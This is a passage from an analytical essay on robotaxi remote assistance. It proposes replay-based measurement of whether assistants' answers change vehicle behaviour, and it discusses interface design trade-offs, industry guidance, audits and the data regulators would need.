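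Engineers can then mark each action as one the assistant can select, can express another way, such as by drawing, or cannot express. In the parked-van case, the assistant cannot express rerouting, pulling to the kerb or calling field staff. An action may be missing from the menu for a good reason, such as being illegal on that street, or a poor one, such as nobody having built it, so someone should record the reason.

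The log needs an extra category for sessions that the vehicle resolved before the assistant answered. Waymo says these are the vast majority of sessions. Without this category, a "pass" answer that arrived after the taxi had decided to pass would look like advice the taxi had followed. The log should also contain the question, the options on the screen and the pictures the assistant saw. After a session ends, May Mobility does not keep the raw data it streamed to the assistant, so its screen recordings may be the best remaining evidence of what the assistant saw.

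The replay takes the most work. Engineers should first rerun the session with the original answer, using the software version that was on the vehicle that day. If the simulated taxi does not do what the real one did, they cannot rely on the replay for that session. If it does, they should change only the answer and run it again. They should also run it with no answer, and with the same answer given 30 seconds later.

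In a simple replay, other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the taxi does, so a cyclist who steered round the stationary taxi would still swerve in a version where the taxi is no longer there. The simulated cyclist has to react to what the taxi does in each version. Nobody knows exactly how the real cyclist would have reacted, so engineers should run each version many times, varying the cyclist's reaction.

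The team also has to decide in advance what counts as a difference, such as a different manoeuvre, a delay of more than ten seconds, or half a metre less room for a pedestrian. If it chose the threshold after seeing the results, it could produce almost any figure it liked.

Some of the tools exist. Waymo trains assistants on playback of recorded events, and May Mobility builds simulations of sessions that its staff could have handled better. But sessions chosen because they went badly would distort the estimate, so the company needs a random sample. It should also take a second sample of risky manoeuvres and report it separately, because a random sample may contain very few of them.

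The question to assistants should match what the replay measures: "If you had answered differently, would the vehicle have done something different?" Asking how much control they felt would lead them to judge something else. The company should ask before the assistants see what the vehicle does, because good results can affect their answer. *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (Berberian, Le Blaye and colleagues, 2012) describes a preliminary experiment in which people helped a semi-automated robot past obstacles in a video game, with 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the authority over its movement. Their feeling of control depended on how much authority they had, but also on how well the task went.

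The same approach, with some changes, works for a driver who shares the steering with software. There are no separate answers to swap, so engineers would rerun the drive with the driver's steering weakened, delayed or removed, and ask the driver how far the car would have left its path. A simulator study should also switch the assistance off without warning to test whether drivers who feel in control can take over.

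### An example with 200 sessions

Suppose a company samples 200 remote sessions. Assistants believe their answer decided what the vehicle did in 160 of them. When the company replays the sessions, it finds that a different answer would have changed what the vehicle did in 60.

believed influence = 160 ÷ 200 = 80 per cent

influence in replay = 60 ÷ 200 = 30 per cent

gap = 80 − 30 = 50 percentage points

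With 200 randomly chosen, unrelated sessions, the sampling error on the 30 per cent is about 6 points either way, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. Assistants overestimate how often they decide the outcome. But the totals are not enough to identify the sessions they are wrong about, and three very different groups of assistants could produce the same gap.

| | Thought it mattered, and it did | Thought it mattered, but it didn't | Thought it didn't matter, but it did | Thought it didn't matter, and it didn't | Judged correctly |
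|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest possible overlap | 60 | 100 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| No relation between belief and fact | 48 | 112 | 12 | 28 | 76 |
| Smallest possible overlap | 20 | 140 | 40 | 0 | 20 |

Assistants with the greatest overlap claim too often that their answers count, but they never overlook a session in which they do. Those with the smallest overlap overlook 40 of the 60 sessions that depend on their answers. Overlooking such a session is the more dangerous mistake, because the assistant may then treat its answer as a formality.

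A company could have no gap between the two totals even if its assistants misjudged many sessions. For example, assistants might think they had decided 60 of 200 sessions, and replay might also show 60. If their beliefs were unrelated to what happened, only 18 sessions would be in both groups, and the assistants would have misjudged 84 of the 200.

A simple way to check for this is to compare how often assistants claim influence when they have it and when they don't:

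discrimination = share claimed among sessions that mattered − share claimed among the rest

If the overlap is as large as possible, assistants claim all 60 of the sessions that mattered (100 per cent) and 100 of the other 140 (71 per cent), a difference of 29 points. The difference is zero if there is no relation and minus 67 if the overlap is as small as possible. The remedy depends on this score. Assistants who score 29 may only need to learn that the vehicle often acts alone. If they score zero, they probably cannot tell from the screen when they matter, and telling them to claim less would close the gap without improving their judgement of any particular session.

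Engineers should also sort the 60 sessions by consequence. In most of them, the answer might have got the taxi moving 20 seconds earlier, but in two it might have sent the taxi past a school bus. They should check those two by hand, along with some sessions in which replay found no difference, in case the simulator was too crude to show one.

### Seven design measures

The evidence for possible improvements is uneven.

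| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| "Cannot tell" and "none of these" | Proposed only |
| Free path drawing beside a menu | Tested separately in simulation; both together only in a prototype |
| Staying stopped as the default | In use; judged mainly from incidents |
| A second opinion before risky moves | Proposed only |
| Feedback on what became of the advice | Proposed only for remote assistance |
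| A plain display of who holds control | Tried in prototypes |
| Steering forces that signal intention | Tested in driving simulators |

A "cannot tell" button lets an assistant report doubt instead of guessing. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, highlights the yes-or-no question that came before the Austin school bus incident. A third answer might have helped there, but only if it led to something useful, such as another camera view or a more experienced colleague. If "cannot tell" only made the car wait, it would not increase the assistant's influence, measured by the number of different outcomes their answers can produce. The company would still learn that the assistant was unsure, which it cannot learn from a "yes". Assistants may overuse the button, especially if the company penalises wrong answers but not unnecessary doubt.

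"None of these" is for a different problem, when every option on the screen may be bad. *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) describes a similar design, a touchscreen prototype with one tab of commands suggested for the situation, such as "Bypass from Left", and another with all commands. The suggestions depend on the vehicle correctly recognising why it is stuck, and the second tab is for cases where it hasn't. A suggested command can also be useless to the operator. When fourteen people with experience of remote operation, or of developing systems for it, tried the prototype in three scenarios, four were reluctant to use a suggested U-turn at a busy junction because it would not get the vehicle where it was going.

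Free drawing lets the assistant specify a route that is not on the menu. In the simulated roadworks described earlier, people resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw, but the menu in that study always included a correct path. Tener and Lanir recommend offering both methods, because "Turn Right" is quicker to select than to draw, while getting round an ambulance in a traffic jam may require a particular path. One of their participants objected that a drawn path is static in a dynamic world, and the path may indeed be out of date before the vehicle follows it. Their prototype let people press only preset points on the screen, so it did not test how well they could draw freely.

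In some situations, neither method may be enough. One participant estimated that commands would work in seven cases out of ten and that the rest would need remote driving. Four preferred a steering wheel and pedals for the busy junction. They were used to driving vehicles remotely and so were probably keener on a wheel than new recruits would be, but their objection about needing to react to a motorcycle is reasonable.

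A vehicle that stays stopped until an assistant responds gives the assistant time to think, and it will not start moving if the connection is lost. But it holds up everyone behind it. Tandon and colleagues cite complaints from San Francisco's transport agency about robotaxis that stopped in travel lanes and blocked buses, light rail and streetcars. Aurora's default is more flexible. If no assistant responds, its trucks are supposed to carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. This is better than stopping wherever the truck requested help, provided the software can recognise a safe place to stop. It may not be able to do so if the truck requested help because the software could not interpret the scene.

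A second assistant can catch a mistake only if they don't make the same one. Suppose each assistant wrongly approves a dangerous move once in 100 cases. If their errors were unrelated, both would approve it once in 10,000. But the same dark picture or confusing question may mislead both. If half of the first assistant's errors have causes that also mislead the second, both will approve a dangerous move about once in 200 cases. The second assistant should therefore not see the first answer, and should ideally get a different view or a differently worded question.

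Requiring two approvals also stops more safe moves. If each assistant wrongly refuses 5 per cent of safe moves, and those errors are unrelated, the pair will refuse nearly 10 per cent. A company could limit the delay by requiring a second approval only for moves that could injure someone or break the law.

Feedback should tell assistants whether the taxi used their "pass" advice, changed it, rejected it or had already moved. An assistant who saw that the vehicle check had rejected 30 of their last 100 answers would at least know that the check was active. But showing only the result could make things worse, because assistants may take a pass that follows their click as proof that the click caused it. Feedback should therefore also include what the taxi did in a replay with "wait" as the answer. A weekly review of a few sessions could perhaps provide this, so that assistants don't have to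 watch every vehicle to the end.

No experiment on remote assistance seems to have tested this kind of feedback. The closest evidence comes from the robot game, where Berberian and colleagues showed some people the commands that the automation was sending, and this made no difference to their feeling of control. That result is discouraging but only loosely related, because those people learned what the automation was doing, not what had happened to their own commands.

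A display of who holds control can confuse people. Tener and Lanir's prototype displays one of three "control owners": the vehicle, the remote assistant or the remote driver. It lists the remote assistant as the owner whenever someone guides the vehicle by commands, even though the vehicle still steers and brakes. One participant thought that control had passed to the passenger. Tener and Lanir attribute part of the confusion to the lack of a live simulation, but the label is also at fault because it equates guidance with control of the vehicle.

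Two short statements would be clearer. The first could read "The vehicle is driving", and the second either "It will wait for your answer" or "It may move before you answer". The second matters more because it describes the assistant's actual influence. It would also have to be true, so the software must keep track of which kind of request it has sent.

Colour is another way to signal a change of role. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (Wolf and Diermeyer, 2025), the display turns from green to blue when the vehicle needs human input. Thirty-six people tried two versions online, one of which showed less information while the vehicle drove itself. Both versions changed colour, so the comparison cannot show whether the colour change helped people understand who was driving.

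Steering forces work only for someone holding a wheel. If the system pulls left, the driver feels it before the car has moved far and can resist at once. Of the seven measures, this one has the best experimental support, which comes from George and colleagues' comparison of shared and traded control. But a strong force could lead a driver to give in to a mistaken system. Designers need to keep the force light enough to overcome easily, and should test it with failures the driver does not expect.

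### What each improvement costs

Every option on the screen takes time to read and rule out. Several of Tener and Lanir's participants said the live video held so much of their attention that they might miss a warning at the edge of the screen. If a designer adds "cannot tell", a drawing tool, a control display and a feedback message, the assistant could miss all of them. It makes sense to keep common answers on the first screen and put rare ones a click away, but "cannot tell" should stay on the first screen because people need it most when they are short of time.

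A strict check by the vehicle on assistants' advice blocks good advice as well as bad. Suppose assistants click "pass" 1,000 times and are right 980 times. A check that catches 90 per cent of the wrong answers and blocks 10 per cent of the right ones will stop 18 bad passes and 98 good ones. That may well be worthwhile if a bad pass could kill someone and blocking a good one delays the vehicle by a minute. But most of the answers that assistants see blocked will be sensible, and they may conclude that either the check or their own advice is useless.

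Tener and Lanir propose letting the human overrule "logical" constraints, such as a solid line or a shadow that the vehicle has mistaken for an object, but not physical ones, such as a wall or a deep puddle. This rule is sensible for the solid line but much harder to apply to the shadow, because the vehicle asks for help precisely when it cannot tell a shadow from an object. Designers have to decide whether the human or the vehicle has the final say in that case, and either choice will sometimes be unsafe. One compromise would be to let the vehicle move very slowly and stop if it detects contact or a change in the object. But this could still mean hitting a person, so the human should not be able to overrule the vehicle when the object could be one.

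Staffing limits how long an assistant can spend on each request. An assistant who receives a request every 30 seconds and takes 15 seconds to answer is busy half the time. If the company tells them to spend 30 seconds on each request, they have no spare time, and a queue will form as soon as requests bunch together. Telling assistants to take more care will achieve little unless the company also puts more people on duty or fewer cars on the road.

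Tiredness matters too. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with lunch and other breaks. May Mobility's shifts last seven hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Neither company has published how accuracy changes over a shift, though each could presumably measure this from its records.

Guiding vehicles by command may also save less time than companies hope. Tener and Lanir point out that an assistant still has to watch the vehicle carry out a command, and suggest that the assistant could deal with another vehicle while watching. That would let each assistant handle more vehicles, but it would divide their attention. An assistant who has sent a vehicle across a solid line should not read another vehicle's question while the first is still crossing.

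### Comfort without influence

Designers can make supervisors feel more in control without giving them more influence. Tener and Lanir's prototype shows a virtual red wall in front of the vehicle and lights up its brake lights when it brakes, to increase the operator's feeling of control. They conclude that designers should try to increase this feeling in every possible way, for example by showing a map of a larger area and the operator's queue of tasks.

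There is a case for this, because an assistant who feels powerless may stop trying, and an anxious one may answer badly. Most of the features participants asked for are also useful in themselves. A map can reveal that the next street is open, and the red wall correctly shows that the vehicle is braking. These features could improve the assistant's answers and so give the assistant more influence over good outcomes, even though the vehicle check stays the same.

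However, the recommendation to raise the feeling of control "in all possible ways" goes too far, because it would justify a caption reading "following your instruction" over a vehicle that had ignored the instruction. A button that does nothing may be harmless to someone with no safety role, but an assistant who believes it works could press it instead of calling for help. Three of Tener and Lanir's participants worried that the game-like view might make operators treat a dangerous job as a game, and a more comfortable interface could have the same effect.

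Designers could use the session-by-session test to separate the two kinds of feature, with assistants working some sessions with a feature and some without it. They should keep the feature if it improves the assistants' answers or helps them judge when those answers matter, and remove it if it only makes assistants claim influence more often, even if the assistants like it. Misleading supervisors would also undermine the tracing condition for meaningful human control.

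### Industry best practice and its audits

The main industry guidance, a 25-page document from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023), describes the process of remote assistance, gives examples of what should trigger a request, lists data that vehicles might send, and makes suggestions about training. AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* recounts one of its examples, in which construction equipment blocks a lane and temporary markings lead onto the shoulder, where the vehicle may not normally drive. An assistant looks at the sensor data and confirms that the vehicle may proceed.

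The guidance treats assistance as not safety-critical, because the vehicle is responsible for driving safely and assistants are not expected to spot a danger and step in. This is consistent as a description of formal control but much less convincing as a description of influence, since the assistant in the example decides whether a vehicle drives onto the shoulder. If workers are standing there and the vehicle fails to detect them, it could injure someone after the assistant confirms the maneuver.

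The safety engineer Philip Koopman told AutoVision News that the guidance was useful and timely, and that it made clear the vehicle keeps full responsibility for safe operation. But in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, he writes that the guidance needs a lot of work and strongly disagrees with any notion that assistants have no role in safety. The two positions are compatible if assistants can influence safety without being responsible for it. Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* replaces the choice between "assistant" and "driver" with six roles: operator, supervisor, decision-maker, responder, standby and maintainer. The assistant who answered the question in Austin fits "decision-maker" far better than "driver".

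AVSC (2026), the consortium's newer best practice on training and assessing assistants, could naturally include a test of whether assistants know when their answers affect the driving. The published summaries of the consortium's two documents mention neither such a test nor a replay to check whether an answer changed the driving.

Audits have followed the same priorities. Waymo (2025) announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance programme and confirmed that it followed the 2023 best practice. The auditors reviewed training and how Waymo puts its policies into practice, and spent several days watching operations. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey, they also examined whether the work met the definition of remote assistance rather than remote driving, which is a check of formal control. Neither account describes measuring how much the assistants'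 answers affected the vehicles, or how much the assistants thought they did.

Companies' internal audits also mostly examine the human. Tesla's team leads review randomly chosen requests to check whether the assistant took the correct action, and give extra coaching to anyone who didn't. Replaying the same requests with a different answer from the assistant would add little work, at least for a company that already has a simulator. It would show when coaching is pointless because the vehicle would have done the same thing whatever the assistant answered.

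Other standards may come closer to testing performance. ISO (2025) sets out requirements and performance test procedures for remote support of low-speed automated driving systems, so standardised tests of remote support are feasible in principle. The consortium's definitions may also spread. A proposed change to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which accompanies draft UN rules on automated driving, refers to the 2023 best practice. It describes remote intervention as support for tactical decisions while the automated system continues to perform the whole driving task. This definition settles who formally drives, but regulators who adopt it will still need a separate way to find out who determines what happens.

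### What regulators would need to know

The proposals before American lawmakers cover only part of this. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found no federal standards for remote assistance and announced a bill on assistants' location, qualifications, connection delay and reporting. In January, the office announced a separate bill that would require companies to report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Stoppages per mile would help show how well "stay stopped" works as a default, but they cannot show whether assistants' answers mattered.

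A California bill on remote assistants passed the state Senate by 27 votes to 9 and reached an Assembly committee in June 2026. It would also set requirements for manual override systems, emergency response and data management, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's bill analysis, *SB 1246* (2026). The data rules could be the most useful part if they require companies to keep the data needed for a replay.

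To judge actual influence, a regulator would need the following from each company:

| What to report | What the regulator could learn |
|---|---|
| Requests per trip, with those that hold the vehicle in place counted separately | How far the service depends on assistants |
| Share of answers used, changed, rejected, too late or no longer needed | Where assistants lose influence |
| Results of replaying a random sample, and a separate sample of risky moves | How often, and how seriously, an answer matters |
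| Typical and longest waits for an answer, including the busiest hour | Whether options expire before anyone can use them |
| Questions, menus and defaults, with the dates of any changes | What assistants were able to express |
| Assistants' beliefs about the replayed sessions | Whether they know when they matter |

After a serious incident, the company should hand over the full record of the session and a replay showing each answer that was on the screen.

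Companies will object that these figures are trade secrets. Waymo wrote in its letter that such details were not appropriate for a document that might be published without legal protection. That objection does not rule out a confidential report to a regulator, and the public could then see totals for each company without the design details. Companies have the least reason to keep secret the share of sessions in which an answer changed the driving, because a competitor could learn little about how the software works from one percentage.

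May Mobility raised a better objection, that companies measure these things differently, so the numbers could be misleading. One company might count a cleanliness check as a session, while another counts only questions about driving. This is a reason for the regulator to define a session, a changed plan and a late answer before collecting any data. The regulator should also choose the sample of sessions itself, or have an independent auditor choose it, because a company could pick easy ones.

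A regulator should not set a target for influence, because a company could raise its figure by weakening the vehicle check or lower it by programming cars to ignore good advice, and either change could make the roads more dangerous. The figures are more useful for checking a company's claims. If a company tells the regulator that its assistants play no part in safety, but replay shows that their answers decide whether its cars pass stopped school buses, the regulator can require evidence that those answers are reliable.
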